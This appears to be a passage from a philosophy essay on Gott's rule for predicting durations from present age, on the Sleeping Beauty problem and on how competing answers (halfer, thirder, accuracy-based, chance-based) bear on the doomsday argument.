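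Sober says that when you have no data, you should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that you still have to think something in the meantime. If one geyser is a few seconds old and another is millions of years old, Sober would have to be equally unsurprised to see either stop. He could answer that, for all you know, most geysers last just a little longer than the old one has. Monton and Kierland accept that this is possible and that his agnosticism is not irrational, but they think possibilities in which the old geyser's end would be surprising are more likely.

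They seem to be right about the geysers, but humanity is a different case, because we have data on how long many ordinary species last. Gott claims only that his forecast is arguably the best available until we know how long other intelligent species last. Sober sees no reason to wait for that information when we already have the data on ordinary species.

### Whether old things are just easier to find

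Caves and Olum object to the derivation itself. A geyser that lasts a thousand years is a thousand times more likely to be shooting when you visit than one that lasts a single year. Finding it in progress should therefore make you multiply your prior by T, before you learn its age. The age then brings in the factor of 1/T, and the two cancel:

P(T | in progress, age t) ∝ T × 1/T × P(T) = P(T), for T > t

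You keep your original prior and discard the lifetimes that are too short. Olum notes that this resembles the way SIA cancels the doomsday shift. Here, though, you can check the answer. If you find a radioactive nucleus whose average lifetime you know, its age should not affect how much longer you expect it to survive. You get this result only if you include the factor of T.

Monton and Kierland give three replies. First, the Jeffreys prior may already describe things that now exist, as both geysers do, so that it already includes the factor of T. Second, the factor assumes that geysers are scattered evenly through time, and you might know otherwise. If every geyser there will ever be is shooting now, the long-lived ones are no easier to find. Third, you might be more likely to come across a process at some stages of its life than at others. The 1/T would then be wrong, and the factor of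 T would not cancel it exactly.

Only the first reply defends Gott's numbers for someone who knows nothing about geysers. The other two require special knowledge, and show only that age can be informative to someone who has that knowledge. But the first reply is good, and Caves's own mathematics supports it. He shows that the rule follows if the prior for all things, past, present and future, is proportional to 1/T². Multiplying that by T gives the prior for things in progress, which is the Jeffreys prior. The two sides disagree about which collection of things the prior describes, but their calculations give the same result.

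The cancellation doesn't rule out Gott-like shifts in general either. Suppose half of all geysers last an hour and half last a year. If one has been going for two hours, you can tell it is the longer kind simply by discarding the lifetimes that are too short. Whether greater age predicts a longer future depends on the shape of the prior. Olum's figures for Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 provide a real example. The distribution of running times T peaks at 50 to 100 days, then falls off roughly as 1/T to the power of 1.7, which is close enough to 1/T² to explain why Gott did well with long-running shows. His rule does badly with new ones. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, when the true figure was about 78%.

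### Two plays and six dogs

Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, argues that Gott's rule cannot be right in general. Suppose play A has been running for 90 weeks and play B for 10. By the rule, B has an even chance of still running 10 weeks from now. But the two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so there is an even chance that both will still be running then. If B's survival is as probable as the survival of both, then A is certain to be running if B is. That is absurd, since the rule gives A a one in ten chance of closing by then.

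A commenter on the post replied, citing Monton and Kierland, that the overlap between two plays' runs cannot have the same prior as either run. This is surely correct, but Weatherson answers that if knowing that something is an overlap counts as special information, then we have special information about practically everything. Jaynes's argument does not help, because an overlap is an unknown length of time just as a play's run is. We still have to choose which durations to treat as unknown, and we cannot make that choice on the basis of ignorance alone.

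Caves returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) because he thought that those who had cited his first paper, including Monton and Kierland, had missed its point. However lifetimes are distributed, about half of the things in progress today will be in the first half of their lives. This is all that the random observation time implies, and it holds for things whose age you don't know. Among things that are exactly 12 years old, the share that will last another 12 years depends entirely on the distribution of lifetimes.

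Gott listed the 44 plays running in New York when his paper appeared. By the start of 2002, 38 had closed, and according to a count in Sober's notes, Gott's date fell in the first half of the run for 20 of them and in the second half for 18. This nearly even split fits Gott's rule, but Caves expects the same from any sample chosen without regard to age, and it does not give the odds for a play in its first week.

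Caves had tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department, six of them over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under Gott's rule, Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. He declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule was about a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, before any had doubled its age. Monton and Kierland could point out that everyone knows roughly how long dogs live, so the bet tested a claim they don't defend.

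Caves's position is close to Monton and Kierland's. He accepts that Gott's rule is "your best bet" when you can identify no time scales, and they accept that you can usually identify some.

Monton and Kierland leave open whether humanity is one of the exceptions. They say the doomsday case raises further controversies, including SIA, that are beyond the scope of their paper. Olum argues that our past is nearly irrelevant to the main dangers, because it hardly matters how many millennia passed before we acquired the means to destroy ourselves. A sensible prior would have two peaks, one for destruction fairly soon and one for a very long future spread across the galaxy. Gott's prior, which has neither peak, implies that a thing's chance of ending in any given year is one divided by its age, which for humanity is 1 in 200,000. It also implies that this chance has been falling steadily since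 our species began, including since 1945.

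## What Sleeping Beauty should believe, and what follows for doomsday

The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same issue as the doomsday argument, but with one person and one coin. Elga (2000) made the problem well known among philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget having woken, and then toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands Tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What should her credence in Heads be?

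Halfers say that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake, so she has learned nothing. Thirders say it should be 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow Heads.

Elga's main argument for 1/3 considers a single run of the experiment. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the result was Tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two Tails possibilities are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. The two Monday possibilities are therefore equally likely too, so each of the three has probability 1/3.

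The philosopher David Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, and that Beauty has none when she wakes. Her credence in Heads stays at 1/2, and the two Tails possibilities get 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, one of these drops out:

P(Heads | Monday) = 1/2 / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Beauty is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land Heads. This is much like Eve's confidence, under SSA, that she will not conceive.

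Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, calls the Sleeping Beauty and doomsday cases "very similar". Heads corresponds to a short human future, Tails to a long one, and learning that it is Monday to learning an early birth rank. On Lewis's answer, Beauty's credence in Heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. This is the doomsday shift, with a factor of two in place of a thousand. Elga's answer resembles SIA in that her credence in Heads first falls to 1/3, because Tails brings more wakings, and then returns to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Anyone who thinks her credence should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday has a reason to doubt the doomsday argument.

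### Forgetting what day it is

Elga thought the case also refuted Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, according to which, if you are certain that your credence in something will be x tomorrow, it should be x today. On Sunday Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, but she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. Elga found this surprising because nothing seems to go wrong with her mind in between, since she takes the drug only after the first waking.

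Monton argued in 2002 that something does go wrong, because Beauty forgets her place in time. To show that she has lost a belief, and not just that the date has changed, he divides time into "Tays", which run from 11 a.m. to 11 a.m. Beauty falls asleep at 11 p.m. on Sunday knowing that it is Tay 1. When she wakes at 9 a.m. on Monday, it is still Tay 1, but she no longer knows it.

Van Fraassen already had a way to reconcile Reflection with forgetting. In his example, he eats a croissant for breakfast, which he rarely does, and in a year he will have forgotten it. He says he will then have no definite opinion about what he ate that day, and he represents this with a set of probability functions whose values for his having eaten a croissant run from 0 to 1. Reflection then requires only that his present credence lie in that range, as any credence does.

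The same approach would work for Beauty. If she knew it was Monday, her credence in Heads would be 1/2, and if she knew it was Tuesday, it would be 0. So when she wakes, her credence could be vague, covering the interval [0, 1/2], which includes the 1/2 she held on Sunday. Monton points out that Elga's argument cannot rule this out, because Elga assumes that she has a single credence.

But Monton thinks the device fails. Suppose a stalker has been filming van Fraassen for years, and van Fraassen later watches a reliably dated tape of himself eating the croissant. He should become nearly certain that he ate it. But the standard method conditionalizes each function in the set separately, and conditionalization can never raise a probability of 0, so his opinion stays at [0, 1] whatever the tape shows. Monton says that Beauty's opinion would likewise fail to change when she learned that it was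 Monday, and he concludes that Reflection does not apply to people who forget.

The objection works better for the croissant than for Beauty. Suppose every function in her set gives Heads a probability of 1/2 conditional on its being Monday. Then the only function that gives Heads a probability of 0 is the one that gives Tuesday a probability of 1. Learning that it is Monday rules out that function, and all the others then give Heads exactly 1/2. Van Fraassen could therefore keep the vague answer for Beauty by discarding functions that have been ruled out, though he would still have a problem with the croissant.

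Monton next attacks Lewis's premise that only new relevant evidence changes a credence. In his example, Fred wakes in a windowless room after a very long sleep and sees that his clock reads 11 a.m., so he is confident that it is light outside. He then drops the clock and forgets whether it read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. He should now be less confident, because he has lost evidence. He does have a new belief, that the clock read one or the other, but adding this to what he already knew would not have changed his credence.

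This refutes the premise as Lewis worded it. It does not refute his answer, because he could agree that Beauty has forgotten the day and still arrive at 1/2. Heads is impossible if she is awake on Tuesday, so

P(Heads) = P(Monday) × P(Heads | Monday)

Beauty's credence in Heads is her credence that it is Monday multiplied by her credence in Heads given that it is Monday. For Elga this is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and for Lewis it is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Monton assumes that Beauty's credence in Heads would be 1/2 if she knew it was Monday, which Lewis denies. Even with that assumption, forgetting explains only why her credence should fall below 1/2. It falls to 1/3 only if she is also twice as confident that it is Monday as that it is Tuesday. Monton accepts 1/3 but acknowledges that he has "not directly argued for it".

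### Adding or averaging the errors

In their 2005 paper, Kierland and Monton look for a direct method of setting credences, since conditionalization covers gaining information but not losing it. They propose choosing the credences with the smallest expected inaccuracy. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A credence of 0.8 in rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

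The differences are squared because plain differences would reward exaggeration. If you think the chance of rain is 80% and your score is the plain difference, your expected score is 0.32 for a credence of 0.8 but only 0.2 for a credence of 1, so you would do better to pretend to be certain. With squared differences, the expected scores are 0.16 and 0.2, so you do better to report 0.8.

Let p be Beauty's credence in Heads whenever she wakes. If the coin lands Heads, she is wrong by (1 − p)² once. If it lands Tails, she is wrong by p² twice. You can add the two Tails errors or average them:

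Expected total = 1/2 × (1 − p)² + 1/2 × (p² + p²)

Expected average = 1/2 × (1 − p)² + 1/2 × p²

| Credence in Heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Beauty's expected total error is lowest when her credence in heads is 1/3, and her expected average error is lowest when it is 1/2. Someone who minimizes the total cares about every opinion she holds during the experiment, while someone who minimizes the average cares only about her present opinion. Since she cannot tell which waking this is, the average is her best estimate of her present opinion's error. Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for either goal and hold that both answers are permissible. In 2002, Monton had thought that 1/3 was the correct answer.

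A 2025 post, *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, extends the result from the Brier score to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule on which your own credence always has the best expected score. The post also considers repeating the experiment week after week when Beauty cannot tell any of her wakings apart. If she averages over all of them, the best credence is 1/2 for one run, 5/12 for two, and approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. This is awkward for the halfer option because Kierland and Monton's reason for averaging seems to apply to all the wakings she cannot tell apart. Her credence about this week's coin would then depend on how many other coins the researchers toss.

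### Learning that it is Monday

Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, there is only one waking to score, and both methods give 1/2. Kierland and Monton reject Lewis's 2/3 as implausible, though they offer no conclusive argument against it. They think Lewis's mistake is to conditionalize, which is sometimes inappropriate when self-locating beliefs and information loss are involved. A halfer who follows them therefore says 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day.

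But Beauty loses the information before anyone tells her that it is Monday. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, finds that averaging leads to Lewis's answer if applied consistently. It gives a weight of 1/2 to the Heads waking on Monday and 1/4 to each of the Tails wakings, so Beauty's credence in Monday should be 3/4. When she learns that it is Monday, the most accurate response is to raise her credence in Heads to 2/3. Kierland and Monton avoid this result because they calculate her new credence in Heads afresh from the chance of the coin, whereas Schwarz starts from the credences she already has.

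Schwarz accepts the 2/3, but also thinks that Beauty's evidence on waking, taken by itself, supports 1/3. He thinks she should be a halfer only because her earlier beliefs constrain her later ones. Halfers who prefer to stay at 1/2 can appeal to the Halfer Rule, under which you update your beliefs about the world only on the part of your evidence that is not self-locating. But Conitzer (2016) constructs an example in which this rule prescribes credences that, he argues, nobody could reasonably hold.

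In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's position by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While she dreams, she has no more evidence about the coin than she had on Sunday, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. She cannot tell which day it is, so each of the four combinations of day and coin gets 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, and the other three get 1/3 each. Lewis conditionalizes when Beauty learns the day, so he has little reason not to do so when she wakes. Kierland and Monton could reject both updates, but they could not justify this by information loss, because she forgets nothing between the dream and the waking.

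Ackermans also objects to the way Schwarz averages. Suppose that Tails leads to a million wakings, and that Beauty knows what day it is on all of them except the first two. If the coin lands Tails, her errors on Monday and Tuesday are averaged over a million wakings, so they hardly count. Her best credence in Heads on those two days is then about 0.999998. She should therefore be almost certain that she doesn't have the long future, merely because it is long, which is the doomsday argument applied within a single life. Ackermans proposes to average only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, for a reason like the one Kierland and Monton give. Her best credence in Heads is then 1/2 again.

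### When Tails makes another person

Kierland and Monton do take a side in a second case, which is closer to the doomsday argument because it involves different people. God tosses a fair coin on Sunday night. If it lands heads, he does nothing, and if it lands tails, he creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on an exact duplicate of Earth. They ask what Beauty's credence in heads should be on Monday.

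The arithmetic is the same as before, but they hold that only 1/2 is right. To get 1/3, Beauty would have to add her duplicate's errors to her own, and they think another person's errors should not affect what she believes. She may have an ethical reason to care about those errors. If God were going to hurt each of them in proportion to her inaccuracy, a kind Beauty might wish on Sunday that she would believe 1/3, but that would not make 1/3 the reasonable credence.

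They also argue that 1/3 has unacceptable consequences. Suppose God creates 999 duplicates of Beauty on Tails. Their 2003 draft gives the thirder's credence in Heads as 1/1000, but it should be 1/1001, because Tails results in a thousand people, including Beauty. You presumably also think it very unlikely, but not impossible, that the whole world splits into a billion copies every second. If you reason like a thirder, the odds in favour of this hypothesis grow by a factor of a billion every second. Even if your initial credence was 10⁻³⁰, after four seconds you would favour it by about a million to one, without having observed anything.

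The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who defends 1/3 in the duplication case, told them that his credence in splitting worlds was exactly 0, so conditionalization could never raise it. They answer that if God came to Earth and told everyone that the world was splitting, we would want to be able to believe him. Monton had relied on the same property of conditionalization in arguing against van Fraassen.

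Schwarz, too, objects that a person who adds up errors would become increasingly confident in many-worlds quantum mechanics without any relevant evidence. Philosophers still disagree about how the two subjects are connected. *Reply to Lewis* (2009) argues against Peter J. Lewis that one can coherently accept many worlds and be an ordinary thirder, while Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends the halfer answer for both.

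Kierland and Monton do not discuss extinction in this paper, but their view has a clear consequence for it. Future people are other people, so the duplication case is the relevant one. Someone who did not know her birth rank would keep her credence of 0.05 in the short future, however many people the long one contained. She would stay at 0.05 after learning her birth rank, provided that she did not conditionalize. If she conditionalized, as Lewis does, her credence would rise to 0.98. Their approach therefore blocks the doomsday argument without SIA, but only by giving up conditionalization at the step where the doomsayer uses it.

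This is hard to combine with Monton's 2003 defence of SIA. There he answered the presumptuous philosopher by having her take into account an address that only one person has on either theory. But a duplicate Earth duplicates every address, so whatever Beauty knows about her location is also true of her copy. One person fits the description on Heads and two on Tails, so SIA together with SSA gives Heads 1/3. Kierland and Monton's answer is 1/2, which follows from SSA without SIA, and the doomsayer starts from the same combination. Monton could say that in 2003 he was only removing an objection to SIA, not endorsing it. But the splitting worlds are a new version of that objection, and his reply fails there because the copies share every address.

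There is less conflict with the 2006 paper on geysers, where Monton and Kierland rely on conditionalization throughout. A visitor who watches a geyser for ten more minutes forgets nothing and always knows what time it is. Still, they infer that finding a geyser in its first few minutes is evidence that geysers do not last long, and this has the same form as Lewis's inference from Monday to Heads. They could defend treating the two cases differently by saying that the visitor exists however long the geyser lasts and might have come later, whereas if the coin lands Heads, Beauty has no later waking. But that defence would not let them extend the geyser reasoning to humanity, because if humanity's future is short, there are likewise no later people we might have been.

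### Matching credence to chance

Thomas avoids these difficulties by starting from objective chance. By Lewis's own Principal Principle, if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should normally equal that chance. Thomas holds that the principle applies to people who may not know where or when they are, provided their evidence is fully self-locating, meaning that it picks out at most one person and time in each possible world.

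On Sunday, Beauty's evidence leaves her one possible location in each world, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. The same is true when she learns that it is Monday. When she first wakes, Tails leaves her two possible locations, so the principle does not apply directly. But if she learned that it was either Monday with Heads or Tuesday with Tails, she would again have one possible location in each world, and these two possibilities would also have to be equally likely. All three possibilities therefore get 1/3 when she first wakes. Unlike Elga, Thomas does not need to assume that she should be indifferent between the two Tails days.

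In the doomsday case, Thomas supposes equal chances that humanity will total 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people, and that you are the 70 billionth. Your birth rank picks out one person in each world, so your credence in the short future should be 1/2. This implies that before you knew your rank, you should have favoured the long future by a million to one. Thomas admits that such confidence sounds ridiculous, but replies that you would have been in a ridiculous position, with essentially no idea who or when you were.

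The doomsayer matches her credence to the chance before she learns her birth rank, and Thomas does so afterwards. Thomas's approach seems better, because people who use chances in ordinary life know roughly who and when they are. Lewis held that learning that it is Monday gives Beauty the kind of evidence that overrides a known chance. Thomas answers that her situation once she learns this has the same structure as her situation on Sunday, when everyone agrees that her credence should match the chance. The drawback is that the same reasoning gives a credence of 1/3 when God tosses a coin to decide whether to duplicate Beauty, an answer that Kierland and Monton reject.

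Thomas's main principle also covers only known chances, and nobody knows the chance that humanity will die out early. But the doomsday shift can look just as unreasonable when no chance is involved. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz imagines a device that will either kill everyone or guarantee our survival across many planets for millions of years. It will kill us if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and nobody has been able to measure that digit. The digit already has its value, and we have no reason to think it even rather than odd. The doomsayer would still be almost certain that it is even, because she was born so early.
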